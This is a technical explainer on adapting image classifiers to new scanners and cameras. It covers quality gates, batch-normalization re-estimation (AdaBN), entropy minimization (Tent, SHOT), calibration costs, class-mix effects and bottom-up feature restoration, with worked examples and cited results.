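A quality gate is a program that checks whether an image is good enough to classify. It can request a second photograph or send the case to a person. It helps little when a new scanner produces sharp, well-exposed images, because these pass the gate and the classifier can still misclassify them.

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System* (Beede, Baylor et al., 2020) describes the best-known trial of such a gate in ordinary clinics, where Google's system screened patients in Thailand for diabetic eye disease. Nurses often photographed patients' eyes in poor light, and the system rejected about a fifth of the images. This avoided unreliable grades, but patients with rejected images faced a referral to a specialist elsewhere, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. The harm a gate causes therefore depends on what happens after a rejection, and designers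 should consider this when setting the threshold for image quality.

An input check that accepts too many degraded images can be more dangerous than one that rejects too many usable ones. Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD, relies on cameras alone to detect the road ahead. When Tesla began dropping radar in 2021, it added software to recognize degraded camera images. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, is investigating whether this software fails to detect poor visibility and warn drivers in time.

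NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's analysis found that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine. The agency believes that limits in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting.

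In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (NHTSA, 2026), a July letter to Tesla, asks which visibility conditions the system cannot recognize, how long it takes to recognize an obstruction after it first appears, and how long it then takes to warn the driver. These questions are worth asking about any quality gate on a moving vehicle, where a correct warning can still come too late. The defect is still only alleged, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until September 23 to complete some of its answers.

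## Adapting by new normalization statistics and entropy minimization

If a new scanner changes a hospital's images, the hospital can adapt its classifier using the unlabeled images it already has. The method that takes the least computation is to replace some averages stored in the network. Other methods keep training the network until its answers become more confident. This often makes more answers correct, but it also raises the network's confidence in the wrong ones.

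### New averages for a new camera

Many classifiers contain batch normalization layers, which *Batch Normalization* (2015) introduced to speed up training. Such a layer handles each channel separately, a channel being the responses of one filter across the image. It subtracts the channel's mean μ, divides by its standard deviation σ, and then applies a scale γ and a shift β that the network learned in training:

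$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. During training, μ and σ come from the current batch of images. After training, the network uses fixed values averaged over the source data, so its output for one image doesn't depend on the other images in the batch.

A new camera can make these fixed values wrong. Suppose a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on source images, so a value of 3 is normalized to (3 − 2)/1 = 1. If the new camera halves the channel's values and then adds 3, that value becomes 3/2 + 3 = 4.5, which the old statistics normalize to (4.5 − 2)/1 = 2.5. On the new camera, the channel has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Normalizing with these statistics gives (4.5 − 4)/0.5 = 1, the same result as on source images.

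Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) proposed adaptive batch normalization (AdaBN) in *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation*. The method runs target images through the network, computes a new mean and standard deviation for every channel in every batch normalization layer, and leaves the learned weights unchanged. It has no settings to tune, and it cancels any change that multiplies a channel by a positive number and adds a constant.

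Li and colleagues also tested AdaBN on a real change of sensor. They trained a cloud detector on images from one satellite and tested it on images from two others with different sensors and resolutions. They measured the overlap between predicted and true regions as a share of the area covered by either. AdaBN raised this score from 39.0% to 64.5% on one test satellite and from 14.5% to 29.7% on the other. The detector still did poorly on the latter, so the new normalization statistics removed only part of the difference.

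AdaBN's results on computed corruptions are consistent with what rescaling a channel can and cannot correct. When Eastwood and colleagues applied AdaBN to CIFAR-10-C, accuracy on low-contrast images rose from 32.3% to 87.1%, but on JPEG-compressed images it stayed at about 74%, because compression discards detail that rescaling cannot restore. Black-and-white inversion of handwritten characters is fully reversible, yet accuracy rose only from 5.6% to 8.1%. Inversion multiplies the first filters' responses by −1, so a normalized value of 1 becomes −1, and new normalization statistics cannot correct the sign.

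### How many images the averages need

Averages from a handful of images are noisy. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, therefore blend them with the source averages. For *n* target images, the blended mean is

$$\bar\mu = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{source}} + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{target}}$$

and the variance follows the same rule. The constant *N* sets how much the source statistics count, as if they came from *N* images. In the example above, with *N* = 16, one image from the new camera moves the mean from 2 to about 2.1, 16 images move it to 3, and 112 images move it to 3.75. Schneider and colleagues recommend an *N* between 8 and 128 when fewer than 32 images are available.

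Blending lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C, which measures its errors relative to an older network's, from 76.7% to 71.4% with one image, 65.0% with eight and 62.2% with the whole test set. Without blending, the network needed about eight images to match its unadapted score. In Eastwood and colleagues' experiments on the lymph node slides from Dutch hospitals, AdaBN reached 82.6% accuracy with only five unlabeled patches per class, close to the 84.0% it reached with all the patches.

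Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, studied a version that recomputes the normalization statistics for every batch. On corrupted photographs, about 100 images per batch were enough, and both accuracy and calibration improved. They suggest that corruption pushes a network's internal values outside their training range, where its confidence is unreliable, and that new statistics bring the values back to regions where its predictions are suitably uncertain.

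Recomputing the normalization statistics for every batch is a problem in a clinic because one patient's result then depends on whose images share the batch. Nado and colleagues avoided this by storing the statistics of the first batch from each corruption and reusing them for all later ones, which reduced performance very little. A laboratory could do the same after installing a scanner.

New statistics can also lower accuracy when there is nothing to correct. In Nado and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-v2, a fresh collection of ordinary photographs, accuracy fell from 62.0% to 58.3%, although the expected calibration error (ECE) improved from 0.085 to 0.065. The source averages were still right for these photographs, and averages from a small batch are noisier estimates of the same values.

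Heavily pretrained networks gained little or nothing from adaptation. It lowered the mean corruption error of Schneider and colleagues' ResNeXt-101 from 66.6% to 56.7% when the network was trained on ImageNet alone, but only from 51.7% to 51.6% when it was pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures. A larger pretrained version got worse, with its error rising from 45.7% to 47.3%. Nado and colleagues also found that adaptation hurt a network pretrained on 300 million images, which probably included many corrupted ones. Adaptation could still help with images of tissue in a new stain, which don't resemble everyday photographs.

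### Training toward confident answers

AdaBN restores only the mean and spread of each channel. Entropy minimization goes further and changes learned parameters. The entropy of a prediction measures how evenly it spreads probability over the classes:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

With two classes, a prediction's entropy is 0.69 for an even split, 0.33 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0 for complete certainty. In *Tent*, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) observed that low-entropy predictions on corrupted images were more often correct. They proposed lowering the entropy of a classifier's predictions on the target images, which requires no labels.

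Tent first normalizes each batch with the batch's own statistics. It then adjusts only the scales γ and shifts β, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, by one gradient step per batch. It takes this step after predicting on the batch, so the step affects only later images. On ImageNet-C, new statistics alone gave an error rate of 49.9%, and Tent reduced it to 44.0% in a single pass.

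Tent works only when the classifier is already accurate enough. A network trained on photographs of house numbers misread 18.2% of handwritten digits, and Tent cut this to 10.0%. But when a network trained on handwritten digits was tested on house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. These changes are larger than a new camera would cause, but a severe measurement shift can leave a classifier just as inaccurate.

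### Why mistakes grow more confident too

With two classes, the effect of the loss is easy to calculate. Let *g* be the tumor score minus the normal score, and *p* the tumor probability. Then

$$-\frac{dH}{dg} = g\,p\,(1-p)$$

Each training step pushes the gap in this direction. The push has the same sign as *g*, so it is always toward the class that is already ahead. The formula doesn't use the true label, so a normal patch with a gap of 1 gets the same push toward tumor as a tumor patch with a gap of 1.

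Accuracy can still improve because all images share the same parameters, and their entropy gradients push those parameters in different directions. For example, suppose two tumor patches have gaps of 1 and 3 on the old scanner, and two normal patches each have a gap of −3.5. A new scanner lowers all four gaps by the same amount, and adaptation can only add the same constant to all four.

| Scanner lowers gaps by | Tumor gaps | Normal gaps | Sum of pushes | Outcome |
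|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.5 and 1.5 | −5 and −5 | +0.04 | The constant settles near 2.2, and all four answers are right |
| 2.5 | −1.5 and 0.5 | −6 and −6 | −0.14 | The constant keeps falling, and both tumors count as normal |

With the milder shift, the correctly classified tumor outweighs the misclassified one and moves it back across the boundary. With the stronger shift, the misclassified tumor has more influence, and the classifier goes from finding one of the two tumors to finding neither. Its confidence approaches 100% because giving every image the same answer with certainty has zero entropy.

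Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, add a term that opposes this collapse. Their method, SHOT, freezes the head and trains the whole feature extractor, so that target features come to fit the old decision boundaries. Its information-maximization loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p_i) + \sum_k \bar p_k \ln \bar p_k$$

where *p̄* is the average prediction over all target images. The second sum, the diversity term, is lowest when the average prediction spreads evenly over the classes. With two classes it equals −0.69 for an even split and 0 if every image gets the same certain answer. In the failed case above, it would resist the slide toward calling everything normal.

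The diversity term controls how many images go to each class, but not which ones. Liang and colleagues give the example of an image of the second class with predicted probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Entropy minimization may push the probability of the first class, which is wrong, to 1. The full SHOT method therefore also trains on pseudo-labels, which are labels that the classifier itself assigns to the images. It averages the features of the target images for each class, weighted by the predicted probabilities, and gives each image the label of the nearest average. It then recomputes the averages and labels once. An image with an uncertain prediction can get the right label if its features lie among those of its own class. If most images of a class are misclassified, the averages will be wrong as well.

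### The price in calibration

Eastwood and colleagues used a ResNet-18 to compare these methods on small corrupted photographs. Their version of SHOT used the information-maximization loss without the pseudo-labels. Another method used the classifier's predictions directly as training labels. The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | CIFAR-10-C ECE | CIFAR-100-C accuracy | CIFAR-100-C ECE |
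|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 57.8 | 28.2 | 36.4 | 19.4 |
| AdaBN | 80.4 | 11.2 | 56.6 | 12.5 |
| Simple pseudo-labels | 82.5 | 17.5 | 62.1 | 37.7 |
| SHOT's loss | 85.4 | 14.6 | 67.0 | 32.9 |
| Tent | 86.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 25.7 |

New normalization statistics account for most of the accuracy gain and improve calibration. Entropy minimization adds about 10 points of accuracy on CIFAR-100-C but raises the expected calibration error (ECE) above that of the unadapted model. If a classifier is overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. With SHOT's loss on CIFAR-100-C, that average would be 99.9%, although a third of the answers are wrong. A hospital could hardly use such confidence scores to decide which cases a doctor should review. Restoring the source features instead, as the next section describes, avoids much of this loss of calibration.

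Much of the damage comes from repeated training on the same images. The methods that update weights made 150 passes over the target data. With one pass, Tent reached 63.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100-C with an ECE of 14.3%, so stopping early lowered accuracy by 3 points but reduced calibration error by more than 11 points. But a hospital would have to choose the stopping point without labels. Eastwood and colleagues used labeled target images to choose the learning rate for every method, so all the results in the table are somewhat optimistic.

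Calibration was worst under severe shift. For characters on a background of sky, SHOT's loss raised accuracy from 3.8% to 24.0%, but its ECE was 76.0%, which again means near-total confidence. On the lymph node slides, with all the unlabeled patches, SHOT's loss raised accuracy from AdaBN's 84.0% to 89.9% and lowered the ECE from 13.5% to 9.7%, since near-total confidence adds less calibration error when about 90% of predictions are correct. With 50 patches per class, it was no more accurate than AdaBN.

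*Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) traced how the overconfidence develops by measuring Tent's calibration error on images with Gaussian noise. The error rose steadily, tripling between the first and last model. The noise stayed the same, so a changing environment did not cause the increase.

Adaptation can also raise confidence without improving accuracy in models that match images with text, such as CLIP. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) singles out images whose predicted class stays the same after adaptation, since accuracy on these cannot have improved. For each image, the paper compares the entropy of the adapted prediction with that of the original model's prediction. A deployed system could make the same comparison because it requires no labels.

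*Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) examines a method that adjusts the text prompt a model compares with an image. The usual procedure minimizes entropy over altered copies of the image but then classifies the original, whose prediction may differ. Correcting this mismatch and preserving uncertainty on ambiguous images improved calibration and kept accuracy competitive. The evidence is mainly expected calibration error (ECE), and the paper leaves other measures, such as the Brier score, to future work.

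### Streams that change or never end

Normalization statistics computed from a mixture of devices may suit none of them. If half the images come from the old camera in the first example and half from the new one, the channel's overall mean is 3 and its standard deviation is about 1.3. The original value of 3 normalizes to 0 on the old camera and about 1.2 on the new one, instead of 1 on both. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C together, new statistics reduced the error rate only from 61.1% to 60.9%. A hospital with several scanners should compute separate statistics for each, as Li and colleagues recommend when data come from several sources.

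Separating the sources is harder when conditions drift and nobody records the changes. Tomar (2025) argues in *Adaptive Test-Time Learning Under Domain Shift* that most adaptation methods fail when conditions change gradually and consecutive images resemble each other, as in video from a car. Ten consecutive frames of one street contain less information about the camera than ten unrelated photographs, and they skew the averages toward that street. Tomar's method groups incoming images by similarity and keeps separate statistics for each group.

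Entropy minimization can also make the model collapse on a long stream, because each update changes the predictions that drive the next one, so small errors build up. *RDumb* (2023) introduced a simple baseline that resets the model to its original weights at fixed intervals. This limits how far errors build up, but it also discards anything useful the model has learned.

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) finds that accuracy drops sharply right after each reset and notes that one reset interval is unlikely to suit every case. If a laboratory reset its model every Monday, Monday's first patients would get the least adapted classifier. The paper also finds that performance degrades over long runs on shifts besides corruptions, such as artistic renditions. This happens even in methods that learn from a teacher, a slowly changing average of the model's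 own recent versions, although the teacher should in theory prevent it.

A common safeguard is to skip images whose predictions have high entropy. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), which deals with medical images, points out that the cutoff has to suit the dataset and the model. A wrong prediction can also have lower entropy than a correct one. In the four-patch example under the stronger shift, the correctly classified tumor has an entropy of 0.66 and the misclassified one 0.48, so a cutoff of 0.5 would skip the first and train on the second.

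### Networks without batch normalization

Most vision transformers use layer normalization, which computes a mean and a standard deviation within each image instead of storing averages from training. This leaves AdaBN with no stored statistics to replace, so *Tempora* (2026) left it out of its tests on the transformer ViT-B/16. But *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (2025) used EfficientViT, a transformer with batch normalization layers, and could adapt those layers' statistics in the usual way.

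A network without stored averages can still lose accuracy on images from a new camera. In *Tempora*, the unadapted ViT-B/16 had 32.6% accuracy on low-contrast images. NEO, which re-centers the network's final features, raised this to 58.6%, but it added only 2.9 points on defocused images and less than a point on brightened images and those with impulse noise. LAME, which adjusts only the predictions, lowered accuracy on low-contrast images to 25.7%. A shift in the average features therefore explains much of the loss from low contrast but little of the loss from noise.

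Schneider and colleagues found something similar in residual networks when they replaced batch normalization with group normalization, which computes its statistics within one image over groups of channels. Mean corruption error was 72.4% with group normalization, which was better than the batch-normalized network's 76.7% before adaptation but much worse than its 62.2% after adaptation. Part of the shift changes the statistics that batch normalization uses, so an engineer can correct for that part by re-estimating them on the new images.

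Tent can work on transformers, because layer normalization also has learned scales and shifts. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) compared Tent on networks with batch, group and layer normalization and found the last two less sensitive to small batches, because they don't need other images to estimate a mean. The entropy loss is the same, though, so it can still reinforce wrong answers.

### When the mix of classes changes

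Recomputing a feature's average can cause errors if class proportions change, even with a stable device and thousands of images. Suppose a feature averages 0 in one class and 2 in the other. With equally common classes, the overall mean is 1, and subtracting it puts the class means at −1 and 1, on either side of a decision boundary at 0. If the first class grows to 90% of the images, the overall mean falls to 0.2 and the class means after subtraction become −0.2 and 1.8. Every image has moved 0.8 toward the rarer class. If values within each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, the error rate in the common class rises from 2% to 34%.

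In their blood-cell study, Sharma and Tapadiva found the same effect on real features. They re-standardized the frozen extractors' features with the mean and standard deviation of the target cells, which applies AdaBN's idea to the final features. They tested six mixes of cell types on each of three target datasets, for 18 scenarios, and averaged the results over 15 extractors. Re-standardizing helped when the mix was balanced, but it lowered macro-F1 by 0.07 on a mix typical of normal blood, in which 62% of white cells are neutrophils, and by 0.08 when 80% were neutrophils.

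Larger batches did not solve the problem. On the normal blood mix, the average loss rose from 0.003 with batches of 16 cells to 0.062 with batches of 128. A larger batch gives a more precise estimate of the overall mean, but the overall mean is the wrong one to subtract.

Sharma and Tapadiva's remedy, class-balanced re-standardization, first lets the source classifier assign each cell a type. It then averages the features within each predicted type and gives the types equal weight:

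$$\bar\mu = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\mu_c$$

Here *C* is the set of predicted classes, and the standard deviation comes from the variation within classes. In the two-class example, the balanced mean is (0 + 2)/2 = 1 whatever the class proportions. But the estimate depends on the predictions. With 900 images of the common class and 100 of the rare one, mislabeling 100 typical common images as rare would lower it to 0.5, which is still closer to 1 than the plain average of 0.2.

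| Method | Mean change in macro-F1 | Worst scenario | Scenarios made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain re-standardization | +0.032 | −0.112 | 6 of 18 |
| SHOT's loss | −0.029 | −0.265 | 10 of 18 |
| Class-balanced | +0.059 | +0.007 | 0 of 18 |
| Class-balanced, true labels | +0.098 | +0.023 | 0 of 18 |

SHOT's loss did worst because its diversity term pushes the predictions toward equal numbers of every cell type, and real blood does not contain them in equal numbers. The class-balanced method gained on average in every scenario, and its balanced mean alone accounted for 0.053 of the 0.059 gain. The row with true labels shows how much perfect predictions would have added.

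These averages understate the risk to a single laboratory, which uses one extractor and its own batches. The class-balanced method lowered the score in 29 of the 270 combinations of extractor and scenario, about half of them with extractors from the DinoBloom family. Sharma and Tapadiva recommend batches of at least 32 cells, but on the normal blood mix the method made results worse for about a third of individual batches, whether they held 32 cells or 128. It also lowered the ECE only from 0.35 to 0.29, so a laboratory would still need some labeled cells from the new scanner to correct the classifier's confidence.

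## Adapting by restoring the original features

Entropy minimization trains a classifier to give confident answers, whether or not they are right. Feature restoration, which Eastwood and colleagues proposed along with the term measurement shift, instead trains it to reproduce its original feature distribution. Before deployment, an engineer stores a small record of that distribution on source images. After the device changes, the engineer retrains the feature extractor on unlabeled images until its features match the stored distribution, leaving the head unchanged.

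### What to store

The record is a set of histograms, one for each feature and one for each class score. A program finds a feature's smallest and largest values on the source data, rescales the range between them to [0, 1], and divides it into bins. Eastwood and colleagues use eight bins, six inside the range and one at each end for values beyond it.

Ordinary histograms are useless for this kind of training. Moving a value slightly within its bin changes no count, so there is no gradient to follow. A soft histogram instead splits each value between neighboring bins. With bin edges *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, the share of a rescaled value *z* that goes to bin *b* is

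$$u_b(z) = \frac{e^{a_b/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{a_j/\tau}}, \qquad a_b = b\,z - \sum_{j<b} c_j$$

The constant τ controls the softness. A value exactly on an edge counts half toward each of the two bins it separates. At τ = 0.01, the usual setting in the experiments, a value 0.01 above an edge counts 73% toward the upper bin and 27% toward the lower, and a value 0.05 above it counts more than 99% toward the upper. The stored histogram for feature *d* averages these shares over the *n* source images:

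$$\pi^{s}_{d,b} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_b\bigl(z_d^{(i)}\bigr)$$

The size of the record depends on the number of features and bins, not on the number of source images. Eastwood and colleagues report 0.5 MB for ImageNet, compared with 138 GB for the images, although their formula, at four bytes per bin, gives only about 0.07 MB for a network with 2,048 features. A vendor could therefore ship the histograms with the model and keep the patients' images private.

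Storing only a mean and a standard deviation would take even less space, but it would miss changes in a distribution's shape. On ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, many features have distributions with two peaks, which one can read as "pattern present" and "pattern absent". Under impulse noise, the two peaks merge into one with a similar mean. Suppose a feature is 0 for half the source images and 2 for the other half, so its mean and standard deviation are both 1. If a new camera turns this distribution into a single bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation, recomputing the normalization statistics would correct nothing, even though the histogram has clearly changed.

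### The training step

The method measures the difference between a stored histogram *p* and a current one *q* with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only if the two are identical:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_b p_b \ln\frac{p_b}{q_b}$$

Swapping *p* and *q* gives a different value, so the method averages both directions, which makes the measure symmetric:

$$D_{\mathrm{SKL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

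For example, suppose a feature has three bins, with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on the old scanner and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 on the new one. The two directions are

$$0.7\ln\tfrac{0.7}{0.2} + 0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.3} + 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.635$$

$$0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.7} + 0.3\ln\tfrac{0.3}{0.2} + 0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.676$$

and their average is about 0.655 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If retraining brings the new shares to 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, the divergence falls to 0.023.

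The loss adds up these divergences over all *D* features and all *K* class scores, with π for the feature histograms and ρ for those of the scores:

$$L = \sum_{d=1}^{D} D_{\mathrm{SKL}}\bigl(\pi^{s}_{d}\,\|\,\pi^{t}_{d}\bigr) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} D_{\mathrm{SKL}}\bigl(\rho^{s}_{k}\,\|\,\rho^{t}_{k}\bigr)$$

At each step, the program runs a batch of 256 target images through the network, builds their histograms, and changes the extractor's weights slightly in the direction that lowers *L*.

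Although the head computes the class scores from the features, the score histograms carry some information about how features occur together, which separate feature histograms lack. Suppose two features are both 1 in every tumor patch and both 0 in every normal one, and half the patches contain tumor. If a new scanner makes the features vary independently, but each is still 1 in half the patches, neither feature's histogram changes. The histogram of a class score equal to their sum does change, because the score used to be 0 or 2 and is now 1 for half the patches. In the experiments, leaving out the score histograms lowered accuracy from 65.5% to 62.3% on CIFAR-100-C and from 87.2% to 86.7% on the easier CIFAR-10-C.

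### Early layers first

Eastwood and colleagues get their best results from a variant called bottom-up feature restoration (BUFR). BUFR first retrains only the block of layers nearest the image, for 30 passes over the target data. It then unfreezes the next block and continues upward with a falling learning rate. A change in brightness or focus alters pixels, so the later layers need no change if the early layers can again produce the same edge features as before. Retraining everything at once can also reduce the loss by altering the later layers, which damages what they learned from labeled images.

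Black-and-white inversion shows how completely a first layer can repair a shift. A filter with weights *w* and constant *b* responds to a patch *x* with *w* · *x* + *b*. After inversion the patch is 1 − *x*, and a filter with weights −*w* and constant *b* + Σ*w* gives

$$-w\cdot(1-x) + b + \textstyle\sum w \;=\; w\cdot x + b$$

Once the first layer responds as it did before the shift, no later layer has to change, apart from small effects at the border of the image. On inverted characters, where updating the normalization statistics had barely helped, BUFR reached 88.3% accuracy, about the same as on unaltered characters. When a crystal texture replaced the plain background, retraining only the first layer brought the distributions in all later layers close to those on the source data.

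Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, found independent support for starting with the early layers, mostly in experiments with labeled target images. They retrained one part of a network at a time and froze the rest. On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy was 52.6% without retraining, 79.9% after retraining all layers, and 82.8% after retraining only the first block, which did better than any other block.

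Their tests on real images suggest that the best layer to retrain depends on the kind of shift. On the Dutch lymph node slides (Camelyon17), a vision transformer reached 95.6% when they retrained only the layer that first encodes the image, compared with 92.3% for all layers and 86.2% for none. On satellite photographs, where buildings themselves look different from region to region, retraining the last three layers did best, at 44.9% compared with 36.0% for the first.

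The order of unfreezing mattered less when labels were available, probably because labels already keep the later layers from drifting. On CIFAR-10-C, Lee and colleagues got 80.5% accuracy by unfreezing from the first layer to the last and 79.9% by retraining all layers together. Without labels, the choice of layers can determine whether adaptation helps or hurts. When they minimized entropy over a stream of ImageNet-C images, adapting all layers reduced accuracy from 46.5% to 1.8%, while adapting only the first block raised it to 49.0%.

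The very first layer is not always the best early layer to adapt, especially in transformers. *ZOTTA* (2026) reports that in the transformer ViT-Base, updating layers 3 to 5 worked better than updating everything, and that changing the first layer hurt. *Mint* (2025) adapted a CLIP transformer to CIFAR-10-C and reached 63.6% by updating only the layer that cuts the image into patches, but 71.0% by updating the normalization layers throughout the encoder. The evidence is stronger for leaving the final layers unchanged. *Buffer layers for Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) found that inserting adaptable layers at the final stage tended to lower accuracy. In *FORGE* (2026), which adapts small networks for microcontrollers, recalibrating eight well-chosen layers gained 19.6 points on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 18.4 for recalibrating all 21.

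### Results on simulated shifts

BUFR's advantage is largest on EMNIST-DA, the set of shifted handwritten characters that Eastwood and colleagues built to be hard. The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) in percent, both as an average over all 13 shifts and for the most severe shift, where the characters appear on a background of sky. The SHOT results are for the full method, with pseudo-labels and special source training.

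| Method | Accuracy, all shifts | ECE, all shifts | Accuracy, sky | ECE, sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 29.5 | 30.8 | 3.8 | 42.6 |
| AdaBN | 46.2 | 30.3 | 3.7 | 52.4 |
| Matching each feature's mean and variance | 51.8 | 26.7 | 4.8 | 51.6 |
| Matching means and all covariances | 67.9 | 17.4 | 29.8 | 45.8 |
| SHOT | 80.0 | 19.7 | 55.1 | 42.7 |
| Feature restoration, all layers at once | 74.4 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 58.0 |
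| BUFR | 86.1 | 4.7 | 84.6 | 5.6 |
| Training with target labels | 86.8 | 7.3 | 85.7 | 7.0 |

Histograms did much better than means and variances, but on the sky background the loss alone was not enough. Without the bottom-up order, feature restoration got only 15.3% right and was worse calibrated than the unadapted model. SHOT's results on this shift varied widely, with a standard deviation of 23.5 points over five runs, compared with 0.2 for BUFR.

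BUFR also needed fewer images than feature restoration on all layers at once. It reached 78.0% with five unlabeled characters per class, 235 in total. Feature restoration on all layers at once reached 50.8% with five per class and 75.6% with 400.

On the small photographs of CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, the gains were more modest.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | CIFAR-10-C ECE | CIFAR-100-C accuracy | CIFAR-100-C ECE |
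|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature restoration, all layers at once | 87.2 | 11.3 | 65.5 | 15.7 |
| BUFR | 89.4 | 10.0 | 68.5 | 14.5 |

BUFR was more accurate than the entropy-based methods, which reached at most 86.6% on CIFAR-10-C and 67.0% on CIFAR-100-C. On CIFAR-100-C, its expected calibration error (ECE) was less than half that of adaptation with SHOT's loss. AdaBN was less accurate than BUFR on that dataset but better calibrated, with an ECE of 12.5%. Much of BUFR's lead in accuracy came from a few severe corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C images with impulse noise, for example, BUFR classified 89.3% correctly, compared with 75.3% for Tent.

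The remaining calibration error comes from overconfidence. Restoring the old distribution of class scores also restores roughly the old level of confidence, even though the method doesn't recover all of the accuracy. On unaltered CIFAR-100 photographs, the classifier was 76.4% accurate with an ECE of 4.8%. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 81%. With the same confidence and BUFR's accuracy of 68.5%, the ECE would be about 13%, close to the measured 14.5%.

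### Are the features really restored?

A classifier can regain accuracy without regaining its old features, for example by learning new ones. With simulated shifts one can check, because every altered image has an unaltered original. Eastwood and colleagues run the original through the old extractor and the altered version through the adapted one, and average the distance between the two feature vectors over *N* images and *T* shifts:

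$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|\,g_s(x_i) - g_t(m_t(x_i))\,\bigr|$$

Here *m_t* applies shift *t*. On EMNIST-DA, the distance was 3.2 without adaptation and 1.2 with BUFR. SHOT's loss without the pseudo-labels raised accuracy from 29.5% to 70.3% but reduced the distance only to 2.9. Matching covariances was slightly less accurate, at 67.9%, but reduced the distance to 2.0, so the two methods evidently improved accuracy in different ways.

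Across nine methods, a smaller distance tended to go with a lower ECE, with a rank correlation of 0.6. Eastwood and colleagues call this strong, but with only nine methods, a correlation of that size would occur by chance nearly one time in ten. The distance also has no natural scale, so BUFR's distance of 1.2 shows that it restored the features better than the other methods did, but not how close it came to restoring them perfectly.

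### Results on tissue slides

Camelyon17 is the only dataset in these experiments with a real change of device, and the unadapted network was 55.8% accurate on it. The table shows accuracy after adaptation for different numbers of unlabeled patches per class.

| Method | 5 | 50 | 500 | All (over 15,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBN | 82.6% | 83.7% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Simple pseudo-labels | 82.5% | 83.6% | 85.0% | 90.6% |
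| SHOT's loss | 82.6% | 83.7% | 86.4% | 89.9% |
| Feature restoration, all layers at once | 84.6% | 86.0% | 89.0% | 89.5% |
| BUFR | 84.5% | 87.0% | 89.1% | 89.7% |

With 50 patches per class, BUFR was 3.3 points ahead of AdaBN, while the entropy-based methods did not improve on AdaBN. With all patches, BUFR no longer led, and simple pseudo-labels did slightly better. This task suits pseudo-labels unusually well because it has only two classes and new normalization statistics alone give 84% accuracy.

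An advantage that holds only for small samples is less useful to a pathology laboratory than it seems, because a single slide yields thousands of unlabeled patches. It would matter more where each patient contributes one image, as in retinal photography. Bottom-up training also made little difference on these slides, unlike on the characters. With all patches, BUFR's ECE was 9.6%, almost the same as the 9.7% with SHOT's loss. At 89.7% accuracy, that implies an average confidence of about 99%, which one would expect from a classifier that was 99.3% accurate at its own hospital.

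### When matching histograms is not enough

A perfect match between histograms does not guarantee that each image has its old features back. The rotated cloud of points, mentioned earlier as a shift that unlabeled images can't reveal, shows how costly this can be. Take two independent features, *L*₁ and *L*₂, that both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let a patch be a tumor whenever *L*₁ is positive. A new device rotates the pair by an angle θ:

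$$x_1 = L_1\cos\theta - L_2\sin\theta, \qquad x_2 = L_1\sin\theta + L_2\cos\theta$$

Both new values follow the same bell curve as before, so the loss is zero before training starts. But a classifier that relies on the sign of *x*₁ is now right on only 1 − θ/π of the patches, or 75% at 45 degrees and 50% at 90. Storing the joint distribution wouldn't reveal the angle either. Eastwood and colleagues suggest training the source model to have independent features, so that separate histograms describe the joint distribution better. That could help in other cases, but here the features are already independent.

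Few cameras are likely to rotate features this exactly. But a low loss is still weak evidence of success, so a hospital should check the adapted classifier on some labeled images.

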